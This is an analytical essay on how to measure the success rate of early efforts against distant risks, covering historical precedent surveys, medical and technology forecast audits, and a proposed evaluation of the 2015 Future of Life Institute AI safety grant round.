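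| Choice | Y2K work looks helpful if the judge… | Y2K work looks wasteful if the judge… |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | looks at one bank whose payments would have failed | looks at Bemer's 1971 warning, or at every check of a harmless device |
| Window | includes the recovery in New York in 2001 | stops in January 2000, or includes the repairs that failed in 2020 |
| Goal | asks whether essential services kept running | asks whether the work averted a worldwide catastrophe |
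| Counterfactual | imagines that nobody anywhere made repairs | imagines repairs to essential systems only |
| Side effects and costs | counts new equipment and backup plans | counts what the programmers could have built instead |
| Decision or result | considers what managers knew in 1997 | considers how little went wrong in places that did less |

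## What have attempts to count found?

Nobody appears to have counted how often early efforts against a distant danger succeed. The closest attempt collected such efforts and rated how much they resembled AI safety work. Other researchers have tracked what became of medical promises and technology forecasts, using much better samples but measuring different things.

### Twenty leads from AI Impacts

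In 2020 AI Impacts published the results of a search for people who had acted on a problem at least a decade in advance. Its researchers searched the internet, asked friends and colleagues, and offered a bounty for promising leads. They ended up with 20 cases. Rick Korzekwa, one of the researchers, spent about half an hour on each case and scored it from 0 to 10 on each of Berger's six features and on the severity of the threat.

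The criteria had weights of 20 for years in advance, 10 for lack of feedback, 5 for a complex prediction, 3 for novelty, and 2 each for severity, low scientific concern and a specific solution. (The published page shows the first weight as 520 because a footnote number runs into it, but only 20 fits the averages given in the notes.) Years in advance and lack of feedback therefore account for 30 of the 44 units of weight, or 68%.

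| Case | Score | Promise for further research |
|---|---|---|
| Leó Szilárd (included for comparison) | 7.24 | – |
| Antibiotic resistance | 7.11 | 7 |
| Open Quantum Safe, encryption to resist quantum computers | 6.80 | 5 |
| Nordic Gene Bank, a seed store | 6.74 | 4 |
| Preparation for geomagnetic storms | 6.74 | 5 |
| Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant | 6.74 | 5 |
| Swiss National Redoubt, fortifications in the Alps | 6.60 | 2 |
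| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 6.14 | 6 |
| Panama disease in Cavendish bananas | 6.12 | 5 |
| WIPP, an American nuclear waste store | 6.02 | 4 |
| *The Population Bomb* | 5.99 | 3 |
| Y2K | 5.76 | 4 |
| Asilomar (included for comparison) | 5.70 | – |
| Cold War civil defence | 5.29 | 3 |
| Preparations for a religious apocalypse | 4.88 | 2 |
| Hurricane Katrina | 4.18 | 4 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 4.18 | 4 |
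| Moscow–Washington hotline | 3.90 | 3 |
| English policy reform in the 1800s | 3.89 | 2 |
| Clair Patterson on leaded petrol | 3.74 | 2 |
| The missile gap | 3.22 | 2 |
| PQCrypto 2006, a conference on encryption | Not rated | 4 |

No lead scored above Szilárd's 7.24, and the 19 that Korzekwa rated averaged 5.5. But his high estimate for a case was on average 80% above his low one. More than half the cases could plausibly have scored higher than Szilárd, so the order near the top means very little.

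Antibiotic resistance may rank second in the survey because of a mistake. The case is based on Alexander Fleming's 1945 Nobel lecture, in which the discoverer of penicillin warned that people who took too little of the drug could make their microbes resistant. Researchers had already reported penicillin-resistant staphylococci by 1942, and such infections were common in some hospitals by the end of that decade, but AI Impacts writes that Fleming was more than 20 years ahead of the first documented resistant bacteria. On the survey's scale, 20 years' notice earns 9.6 points and no notice earns 2.75. If Korzekwa credited Fleming with 20 years, correcting this to zero would cut the total from 7.11 to about 4.0.

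AI Impacts judged six cases promising and described five of them: antibiotic resistance, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Open Quantum Safe, geomagnetic storms (solar disturbances that could wreck power grids) and Panama disease. The sixth is presumably PQCrypto 2006, which it mentions alongside Open Quantum Safe. Korzekwa spent 45 minutes on the conference and couldn't find enough information to rate it. This is unfortunate, because the conference was unusually close to early AI safety work. Its participants were trying to protect secrets from a machine nobody had yet built. Their field has also had some success, and the US government published its first standards for quantum-resistant encryption in 2024.

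The scores measure how much a case resembles AI safety work, not whether anyone succeeded. Paul Ehrlich's notorious *The Population Bomb* scored 5.99. The geochemist Clair Patterson, whose campaign helped to get lead out of petrol, scored only 3.74 because he was fighting a problem that already existed, and people preparing for a religious apocalypse scored higher. Some entries, such as Hurricane Katrina, are events rather than efforts, so they can't be counted as successes or failures until someone specifies whose preparations are being judged.

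Korzekwa noted whether each outcome was known but did not rate the outcomes, so the survey yields no success rate. AI Impacts found no clear match in 10 to 20 hours of work, which leaves open whether such efforts usually fail or are just rare.

### Was feedback usually available?

The cases differed most from AI safety work in how much feedback people got. A higher score meant less feedback, and the average was only 3.8, with no case above 7. Even in the cases that had looked like one-shot efforts, people got some feedback. People preparing for Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes, and the Swiss could watch other countries' wars to see which weapons and tactics worked.

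AI Impacts also names years in advance as a weak point, because the average case lost 1.35 points on each of the two criteria. That result comes from the weights, and without them the cases did better on years in advance than on any other criterion.

AI Impacts offers two readings of the feedback result. One is that feedback is abundant in most situations, so people preparing for advanced AI should expect to get some too. The other is that AI safety is a rare kind of problem that offers little feedback, because people may get only one attempt.

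Katrina fits either reading. Engineers had decades of storms to learn from, but these hadn't revealed the faults that mattered when the flood defences of New Orleans failed in 2005 and more than a thousand people died. People who test AI systems also get feedback every day. The dispute is about whether that feedback will reveal the important faults in much more capable systems, and spending half an hour on each historical case can't settle it.

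The search may also have favoured efforts that got feedback, because people who see signs of progress are more likely to carry on and to leave something for a researcher to find. An effort with no feedback may, like the 2006 conference, leave too little on record to rate.

### Medical promises after twenty years

One medical study started with published promises and followed them forward. For *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (2003), Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues searched six leading journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*, for papers published from 1979 to 1983 that clearly promised a new way to treat or prevent disease. They found 101 and checked what had come of each by October 2002.

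| Stage reached | Technologies | Share of the 101 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one published randomised trial | 27 | 27% |
| At least one favourable randomised trial | 19 | 19% |
| Licensed for clinical use | 5 | 5% |
| Widely used for the licensed purpose | 1 | 1% |

With a sample of this size, the true licensing rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

This sample is better than a list of precedents because the team chose papers for what they promised, and a paper that led nowhere was as easy to find in the back issues as one that changed medicine. The recall ratio, *k*, is therefore 1. If someone had listed promising discoveries from memory and found that six in ten had led to a licensed treatment, *k* would have been about 29. The sample is not typical of all research, however, because editors of elite journals had already selected these papers. Promises made elsewhere may well have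 been fulfilled less often.

Researchers had published no randomised trial of 74 of the 101 technologies, and we can't tell how many of those would have worked. Of the 27 with a published trial, 19 (70%) had at least one favourable result. That share is probably too high. Ioannidis's *Materializing research promises* points out that researchers often leave negative results unpublished. If failures went missing here as often as they did among the antidepressant trials, where *k* was about 2, the real share would be nearer 54%.

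A longer wait would probably not have changed much. Technologies with no published human study after 10 to 12 years seldom had one later.

The best predictor of a trial was industry involvement in the original paper. Clinical testing went about eight times faster when an author worked in industry, though the true figure could be anywhere from three to 19. Ioannidis suspects that companies seldom develop ideas they haven't worked on from the start. Companies may also join research that is already close to a product, which would make their involvement look more helpful than it was. Only the first explanation would be a reason to involve AI developers early in AI safety work.

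Many investigators would blame the low rate on poor links between the laboratory and the clinic. Ioannidis thinks basic scientists may have promised too much, because they studied one or a few biological pathways when most common diseases involve hundreds of genes and proteins. If he is right, the 5% partly reflects how freely scientists made promises in 1980, and the same discoveries would have had a higher success rate if scientists had promised less.

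### Forecasts of technology

Japan has surveyed experts about future technology every five years since 1971. Each survey lists hundreds of developments and asks when they will happen, looking about 30 years ahead. The experts then see a summary of everyone's answers and reply again, a procedure called the Delphi method. Expert panels later judged that about 70% of the 4,320 developments in the first five surveys, some of them listed more than once, had come true at least in part (Yokoo, 2011, *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*).

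Nobody could select these topics by their outcomes, because the surveys were published decades earlier. But the panels used a lenient standard that did not compare predicted dates with actual ones, so a forecast could be wrong by decades and still count as realised. For example, just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, experts answering the sixth survey predicted that cloning livestock from body cells would be possible in 2015, a forecast that would count as realised under the panels' rule.

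Much of the 70% also consists of partial successes. According to *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (Institute for Future Engineering, 未来工学研究所, 2011), the share of topics fully realised after about 20 years appears to have fallen from 28% for the first survey to 10% for the fifth. Another 58% of the fifth survey's topics were partly realised.

*HSE Experts Reveal Low Accuracy of Technology Forecasts in Transportation*, an article from HSE University, describes a 2026 paper by its researchers that audited the same surveys and found far lower accuracy. The paper covered 167 transport topics, with 647 observations, and only about 25% of the forecasts were accurate. The second round of questions, which is supposed to improve the answers, was slightly less accurate than the first, at 23.4% against 26.4%. Transport was among the weakest fields in Yokoo's account too, so 25%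 is probably low for technology in general. Oddly, the experts did worst on technologies that were just coming into use, and much better on those still in early research.

American military forecasts seem to have done better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, searched publications from 1990 to 2000 for predictions about 2020. They excluded sources that were vague or had a different horizon, as well as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, purely naval and air technology, and anything too secret to check. This left 81 statements from five sources, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists then judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, as a fully tested system, a product on sale or equipment in use. They could give partial credit.

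The forecasts' average score was 0.76. The share counted as correct is 81% if a forecast has to be at least half true, and 89% if it only has to point towards research that is still active and promising. Forecasts about sensors, electronic warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. In 2025 the same two authors repeated the claim as "76% or better" in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, written for the NATO Defense College.

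The success rate depends heavily on the scoring rule. Kott and Perconti cite an earlier study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14% of forecasts made 11 or more years ahead succeeded. To succeed, the event had to happen within 30% of the forecast period from the predicted year, so a 20-year forecast could be off by up to six years. In the 2018 audit, the technology only had to exist by 2020.

It also didn't measure how difficult each forecast was. One of the 81 statements, from a book published in 2000, was that a tank munition would be laser-guided, although Soviet tanks had been firing laser-guided missiles from their guns since the 1980s. Other statements contradicted each other. One source expected electromagnetic guns on an aircraft and another expected none on any ground or air platform, so about half of such forecasts were likely to be right whatever happened.

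Kott and Perconti consider it a far more serious limitation that they did not count the technologies nobody on their list had predicted. Suppose that 62 of the 81 forecasts came true, and that 62 equally important technologies arrived without warning. About 77% of the forecasts would have been right, but the forecasters would have foreseen only half of the important technologies that arrived. Someone preparing for danger has more reason to worry about the half the forecasters missed.

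### Forecasts of AI

Forecasts of human-level AI are harder to score, and the famous ones are a poor sample. In a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources and found that about 70% of the forecasts in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed by one man in 2011 and 2012.

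Some of the best-known predictions also come from unreliable quotations. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Minsky strongly denied saying so, and the article had many other errors, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". I. J. Good's forecasts are genuine, but he kept changing them. In 1962 he guessed that an explosion in machine intelligence would come in 1978, and by 1970 he expected an ultraintelligent machine around 1994. His record could be counted as two failures or one, depending on whether the count is of forecasts or forecasters.

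A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of what the field believed. Of those surveyed, 27% expected machines with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. Most were much more cautious than the quotations suggest, but more than half still expected success by about 2022, which proved too early.

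### Why the results cannot be averaged

| Count | Population | When the cases were fixed | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 20 leads on early action | By 2020, after many of the outcomes | Resemblance to AI safety work | Average 5.5 out of 10, no success rate |
| Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues | 101 promising papers, 1979–1983 | Afterwards, by a rule that ignored outcomes | Clinical use by 2002 | 5% licensed, 1% widely used |
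| Yokoo | 4,320 topics in Japanese surveys, 1971–1992 | At the time of each survey | At least partly realised, at any date | About 70% |
| HSE University | 167 transport topics from Japanese surveys | At the time of each survey | Forecast accuracy | About 25% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military forecasts from the 1990s | Afterwards, by a rule that ignored outcomes | Technology available by 2020 | 76%, with partial credit |

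The four percentages average 44% if the licensing figure is used for medicine, but that average is not the probability of anything because each percentage measures something different. None of them measures whether an effort made people safer.

Forecast accuracy is the share of predicted technologies that arrive. Arrhenius foresaw part of a problem but did nothing about it. A useful warning can count as a failed forecast if it prompts successful repairs, as some Y2K warnings may have done.

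Clinical adoption is somewhat closer to what matters, since safety research can hardly help if nobody uses it. But doctors can adopt a drug that is no better than the old one, and an AI company can adopt a safety method that misses the most dangerous cases.

Multiplying the figures is no better than averaging them. A 76% chance of foreseeing a technology and a 5% chance of getting research into use would give about 4%, but that result is meaningful only if both figures come from the same kind of effort and the 5% applies to efforts that had already foreseen the technology correctly. Some work also helps even when the forecast behind it is wrong, as better laboratory habits did after Asilomar.

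Reduced risk is a difference between two probabilities:

reduction in risk = *P*(disaster without the effort) − *P*(disaster with the effort)

Each case happens either with an effort to prevent disaster or without one, so nobody can observe the difference the effort made in a single case. Suppose an effort cuts the chance of a disaster from 10% to 8% and never causes one. In a hundred such cases, 90 would end well even without the effort, eight would end in disaster despite it, and two would end well because of it. Someone who counted the cases that ended well would report a 92% success rate, although the effort changed the outcome in only 2% of all cases.

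## What would a fair base rate look like?

A fair count would start from a list written before anyone knew the outcomes and follow every effort drawn from it, as the medical study of 101 promising papers did. Such lists exist for early AI safety work. In July 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute announced 37 grants for research on keeping AI safe and beneficial, and published the title, lead investigator and amount of each. Nobody appears to have followed all 37 to the present. The round can't supply a base rate by itself, but it is a good place to work out how to do such a study.

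### Drawing the cases

Most of the money came from Elon Musk, who pledged $10 million after a conference in Puerto Rico that January. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. According to the Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016), about 300 researchers asked for $105 million in total.

The Future of Life Institute's pages give different totals for the grants it awarded. The annual report gives $7.1 million, and *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives $6.5 million. The individual amounts in the annual report add up to $6,704,830, which is the figure to use because anyone can check it.

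| Type of grant | Number | Amount | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4,756,023 | 71% |
| Research centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | 22% |
| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | 7% |

The median grant was $125,000. The centre, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford, got 12 times that.

An investigator could examine all 37 grants, but a study of how often early work succeeds should take a few from each of many rounds instead. Projects in one round share a review panel, a year and whatever happens to the field afterwards, so they tend to do well or badly together. If *m* projects come from each round and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, then *n* projects carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

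*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If we assume a correlation of 0.1, a modest figure chosen for illustration, all 37 grants provide about as much information as eight independent cases. Forty grants drawn from ten rounds, four from each, provide about as much as 31.

For the 2015 round, the four could be the centre, which received too much of the money to risk leaving out, and three of the other 36 grants, picked by a random number generator. Each of those three would represent 12 grants in the totals. If one of them left little trace, the investigator would have to keep it in the sample and record that fact, because swapping it for a better documented project would reintroduce survivorship bias.

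A fair base rate also requires a fair sample of funding rounds. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* described the 2015 call for proposals as an important step in the development of AI safety research, and people still know about it largely because the field grew. A study that picked only such rounds would miss grants for safety work in fields that faded. It could avoid this by sampling from general lists, such as a national science agency's yearly awards, the programme of a broad scientific conference, or a catalogue of government-commissioned reports. The people who compiled these lists couldn't have known which fields would matter later.

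Even a complete list of grants leaves out the rejected proposals, which are the nearest thing to a comparison group and would be worth adding if the institute still has the files. The review panel was supposed to rank the finalists. Open Philanthropy estimated that about eight of the 37 funded proposals had been below the funding line when it decided to contribute, though the panel might have funded some of them anyway by trimming other grants. Those eight could be compared with the next eight in the ranking, which were rejected but which the panel presumably thought almost as good. With so few proposals in each group, only a very large difference would be detectable, but comparing ten grant rounds this way might be informative.

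### Deciding which cases belong

When AI Impacts collected examples of early action, it asked, in order, how well each case fits the class, whether it succeeded, and how it failed. On its page of examples, it answers only the first question. A study should keep that order and show the people judging fit only documents that predate the award.

Deciding which grants count as anticipatory work would take judgment. The call for proposals, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015), gave priority to research for a time when AI might "greatly supersede current capabilities", but it also welcomed work on near-term problems that could be a first step. So the round funded both Seth Baum's project to model how people might build superintelligence, which is clearly anticipatory, and Heather Roff's study of human control of autonomous weapons, which is not clearly so.

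One workable rule would include a project if its 2015 summary describes a danger from systems more capable than any that existed then. At least two people should apply the rule independently, and the study should report results for both the narrow class and the whole round, since readers will disagree about borderline projects.

People choosing cases for the base rate may be tempted to include whatever looks like AI safety now. For example, Fuxin Li received $121,642 to study when a deep neural network will be wrong. A judge who knows that deep learning went on to dominate AI could easily credit the proposal with more foresight than its text shows.

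### Fixing the tests

The institute asked applicants to say what they would produce and by when, so most of the proposals should already include a test of whether they succeeded. For the rest, the investigator has to write the tests and should publish them before looking at any results.

| Test | What would count as evidence | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The promised papers, software or events | End of the grant |
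| Use by researchers | Later work that depends on the result, by people outside the project | After 10 years |
| Use in practice | An AI developer or regulator adopted the method or rule | After 10 years |
| Difference made | The work would not have happened without the grant | From the application, then interviews |
| Harm | The work sped up something dangerous or displaced better work | After 10 years |

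Ten years have passed since the 2015 round. None of these tests measures whether a project made a catastrophe less likely, and nobody can yet measure that for any of the projects.

Even delivery has to be measured carefully. Open Philanthropy's review repeated the institute's figure of 43 peer-reviewed papers from the round. The institute's programme page also lists 43 publications, but these include working papers and technical reports, one of which dates from 2013, two years before the grants. Checking each project against what it promised would catch these discrepancies.

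The test of use is harder, because people can value the same research for incompatible reasons. MIRI received $250,000 in the round for mathematical work on highly reliable agent design. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found four different cases for that work:

- It sheds some useful light on topics in AI safety.
- It makes researchers less confused about what agents are, and nobody can align advanced AI without that.
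- It leads to a theory precise enough to build at least one safe system from the ground up.
- It leads to a theory precise enough to predict how any AI system will behave, including ones built by methods nobody understands.

The grant could easily pass the first test and fail the last. Rice and Manheim note that supporters have sometimes used more than one of these arguments, or left it unclear which they meant. If people choose the test after seeing the results, a defender will pick one the work has passed, and a critic will pick one it has failed.

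After the round, Open Philanthropy became more worried that some applicants were calling their work safety research when they would have done it anyway. It also thought eight grants had gone to people or groups in the effective altruism movement who would probably have pursued similar projects without the money. The full applications would help to check how much difference the grants made, because applicants had to explain how the project fitted into their current research and list their other funding before anyone knew how the work would turn out.

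### Who should judge

The closest thing to an evaluation of the whole round is the review Open Philanthropy wrote about 18 months in. Open Philanthropy judged four projects particularly likely to help the field grow and nine others promising. It was less interested in six policy and strategy projects, and it thought two rationality training grants were likely to be valuable. Together with the eight effective altruism grants, these groups cover at most 29 of the 37 grants. Of the eight projects originally below the line, six seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

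The review openly states that its confidence is low. But it reports the judgments of Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the round, and Open Philanthropy had helped fund the round. Staff at the Future of Life Institute also read the review before publication. A study should interview people this involved because they know a lot about the projects, but somebody else should do the scoring.

Finding outsiders may take some effort, because the people most interested in this base rate were among the cases. Katja Grace, who wrote the studies of Szilárd and Asilomar, held one of the 37 grants. Owen Cotton-Barratt held another, partly to estimate nearsightedness from historical predictions about how people would deal with coming problems. Nearsightedness is Ord's reason for doubting specific early work.

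Removing names from the proposals would help with only some of them. Stuart Russell's project, summarised along with many others in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, proposed a "cooperative, game-theoretic extension of inverse reinforcement learning", a way for machines to learn what people want by working with them. Anyone in the field would recognise the idea from a well-known 2016 paper, though computer scientists from neighbouring areas might not. The study could ask judges to mark every project they recognised, then report the scores with and without those projects.

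Judges can't assess results without seeing them, so the work needs two groups of judges. The first would rate each proposal's quality and importance from the 2015 text alone. The second would see each proposal's results and apply the tests, without seeing the first group's ratings. Any gap between the two groups' judgements would show how much knowing the outcome had influenced opinions of the original idea.

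### Reporting projects, money and gaps

The one attempt to score whole grant rounds is Sempere (2021), *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. Sempere looked up the results of two rounds from a fund that supports work on the long-term future, including AI safety, at least two years after each award.

| Result | Grants | Share of money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
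| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they received 41% of the money. The six obscure grants in the last row matter more than that difference, because if they all succeeded, the rate was 74%. Sempere also left out five grants because of conflicts of interest, and including them widens the possible range to between 39% and 79%.

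Sempere was at first inclined to count grants with no visible results as failures, but after following up on some of them, found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Publishing the full range of possible success rates is more honest than guessing how the unresolved grants turned out, and it shows where another week of phone calls would help most.

Sempere worked alone, mostly from quick searches, and measured success against expectations. The video-maker Robert Miles, for instance, did better than expected because his views per video grew from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere pointed out that it mattered more whether the videos led to new researchers, donors or some wider change, which was still uncertain.

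Neither Sempere nor Open Philanthropy published a full set of ratings by name, because they feared hurting people with judgments that might be wrong. As a result, nobody else can check the scores. Funders could solve this for future rounds by asking applicants to agree in advance to a published evaluation. For past rounds, an investigator could release anonymous scores and let a second team see the names in confidence.

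Bostrom's centre received one of the 37 grants in the 2015 round, but 22% of the money. Whether that grant succeeded would change the share of successful grants by 3 percentage points and the share of money well spent by 22, so a study needs both rates.

### How recent retrospectives chose their examples

In the last two years, people looking back on AI safety work have mostly started from what became important. Richard Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argues in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* that alignment researchers did a great deal to advance the capabilities that worried them. He takes his examples from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, including WebGPT, a model that could look things up online. Some researchers justified WebGPT as a way to make AI more honest, and much of it went into ChatGPT.

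Ngo recognized some of this himself. His examples are good evidence that safety research can speed up AI, but not of how often it does, because he chose the three leading companies and left out those that fell behind, where safety researchers could hardly have pushed the frontier forward. He writes that he isn't confident the acceleration was bad for the world. His main complaint is that people who achieve the opposite of what they intend shouldn't be trusted with great power.

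Readers of his earlier retrospective, *What just happened?*, raised the missing comparison. One asked how the balance between safety and capabilities would look if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. Another suspected that capabilities had simply been easier to advance, in which case it was unclear that anyone had made a mistake. A third defended agent foundations by naming Newton, Darwin, Turing and Adam Smith, whose simple theories explained subjects that had looked hopelessly messy, but granted that some fields had stayed messy.

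These arguments can affect decisions about current work. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* quotes Ngo's warning that several current strategies may repeat old mistakes, including trying to persuade the US government to take advanced AI much more seriously. A reader deciding whether to stop such work would want to know how similar efforts have generally gone.

*How hard a problem is alignment?* estimates how much labour went into the Moon landings, from the rocket equation of 1903 onwards. It counts foreign work that fed into Apollo, such as 3,000 to 5,250 person-years on the German V-2, but leaves out the independent Soviet programme, which is reasonable if the question is how much work a success took. But the Soviet Union also spent heavily on a Moon rocket that failed on all four launches, so Apollo alone is weak evidence about the odds of success. MIRI's 2015 proposal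 drew on the same history, comparing MIRI's toy models to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's early rocket calculations.

### What a small sample can rule out

Suppose a study follows 20 independent cases and finds no successes. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)²⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 14%. So at 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as about 14%. With 37 independent cases, the limit would be about 8%. If those 37 cases came from one round and provided only as much information as eight independent ones, the limit would be about 31%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 independent cases with no successes.

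Twenty failures and no successes would still be enough to reject the view that early efforts mostly succeed. If half of all such efforts succeeded, the chance of finding no successes in 20 would be about one in a million.

Investigators also need some idea of how many efforts their lists have missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose two people independently compile lists of early efforts, one with 20 cases and the other with 15, and five cases are on both. The second list caught a quarter of the first, so it probably caught about a quarter of everything:

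20 × 15 / 5 = 60

The two lists name 30 different cases, so about 30 more are missing.

The estimate will be too low if both compilers favour famous cases. Suppose there are 300 efforts, 30 of them famous. The first compiler finds 15 famous ones and five obscure ones, and the second finds ten famous and five obscure. On average they will share five famous cases and almost no obscure ones, which again gives an estimate of about 60, a fifth of the true number. The 2013 and 2020 lists would be a worse pair, because they came out of the same project and AI Impacts deliberately put Szilárd and Asilomar on the second. A funder's records and a conference programme would be a better pair, though lists from different fields can overlap too little and push the estimate too high.

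### Rare successes that pay for the rest

An accurate success rate can also lead a funder to the wrong decision. If three efforts in 100 repay their cost a hundredfold and the other 97 return nothing, the success rate is 3%, but the average return is three times the cost. A funder who looked only at the rate would close a very good programme. If the successes repaid only thirtyfold, the same 3% would lose money. Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund had this pattern in mind, and the 2015 call for proposals reflected it by accepting high-risk research if the potential payoff was also very high.

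This makes small samples unreliable. In a programme like the first one, a sample of 20 efforts has a 54% chance of containing no successes, which would make its measured return zero. With one success, the measured return would be five times the cost. A sample needs about 99 efforts to have a 95% chance of including at least one success.

A study should report its few largest successes separately and show how much of the total return depends on each. However, people can excuse any failed programme by saying it might have been a rare hit. That argument is credible only if someone can point to some hits across enough rounds.

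### "Nothing in history is like AI"

The most common objection is that no class of past cases fits. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, and each may have a different success rate. MIRI's project was at once a piece of mathematics, a charity's research programme and an attempt to prevent a catastrophe. Each of these classes would give a base rate, but the data can't determine which one is right.

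Sometimes the choice of reference class doesn't affect the decision. If success rates in the plausible classes run from 2% to 20%, and a funder would pay for anything above 1%, there is no need to settle which class is right. If the funder needs 10%, the choice matters, but it is at least clear where the disagreement lies. The decision being made also limits which classes are relevant. A funder choosing between proposals mostly wants to know how proposals that looked like these have done, regardless of how one interprets broader precedents such as nuclear weapons or the printing press.

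Someone who believes AI has no precedent can reject all of this, but must then also give up Szilárd, the Pessimists Archive and every other historical example, which few people on either side do.

A more constructive reply is to use many imperfect comparisons and weight them by how close they are. The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested a version of this in 2007. They asked experts to predict the decisions made in eight conflicts. Experts who used their own judgment were right 32% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Others listed similar past cases, rated how similar each one was, and recorded how it had ended. An administrator then turned their answers into forecasts, which were right 46% of the time. The rate was 60% for experts who came up with at least two comparisons and had first-hand experience of the closest one.

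Dan Lovallo, Carmina Clarke and Colin Camerer found in 2012 that private equity investors expected much higher returns from a deal they were working on than from past deals they considered similar, and that many lowered their forecasts after making the comparison. In a second study, weighting many past films by similarity predicted film revenues better than relying on a single comparison.

These findings favour a long list over one vivid case, but they don't transfer easily to AI safety, partly because a conflict or a film has a clear result within a few years. The best group in the first study was also self-selected, since an expert with two good comparisons and direct experience probably knew more to begin with. Green and Armstrong's experts also drew their cases from memory. Weighting the cases doesn't remove the effect of the recall ratio, because the cases being averaged are still remembered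 successes. It would be better to draw the cases from old lists, then have judges rate their similarity before learning the outcomes.

### "There are too few cases"

This is true of some classes. Perhaps a handful of people in history have tried to prevent a weapon that could threaten civilisation, and no sampling method will produce more. It is much less true of research projects. The two funders above made 65 grants between them in three rounds, and there are decades of awards in biosafety, nuclear safety and computer security to draw on, but there are too few independent rounds with good records.

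For the rarest efforts, a fair base rate may be a range such as 0% to 31%. That range is too wide to settle whether to fund such work, so people should stop citing history as if it did.

### "A low rate doesn't matter when the stakes are this high"

A low base rate doesn't rule out early AI safety work. The median grant in the 2015 round was $125,000. If a success would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, then with eight billion people alive, a grant of that size with a 3% chance of success would save 240 lives on average, at about $520 each. If the chance of success were only 0.03%, the cost would be about $52,000 per life, which many governments would still consider cheap.

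The "one in a million" figure is invented, though, and the conclusion depends on it as much as on the success rate. High stakes also don't help anyone choose between two ways of reducing the same risk, because they raise the value of both. If early technical research succeeds 0.03% of the time and training future researchers succeeds 3% of the time, with the same benefit from a success, then the training has a hundred times the expected benefit, however terrible the danger is. Muehlhauser and Beckstead were trying to make that comparison in 2013, and it requires success rates.

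High stakes also make mistakes more harmful. If three grants in 100 lower the risk and four in 100 raise it by the same amount, the programme does net harm, and higher stakes strengthen the case for stopping it. Ngo's examples suggest that this is a practical concern, but Sempere's scale had no category for a grant that made things worse.
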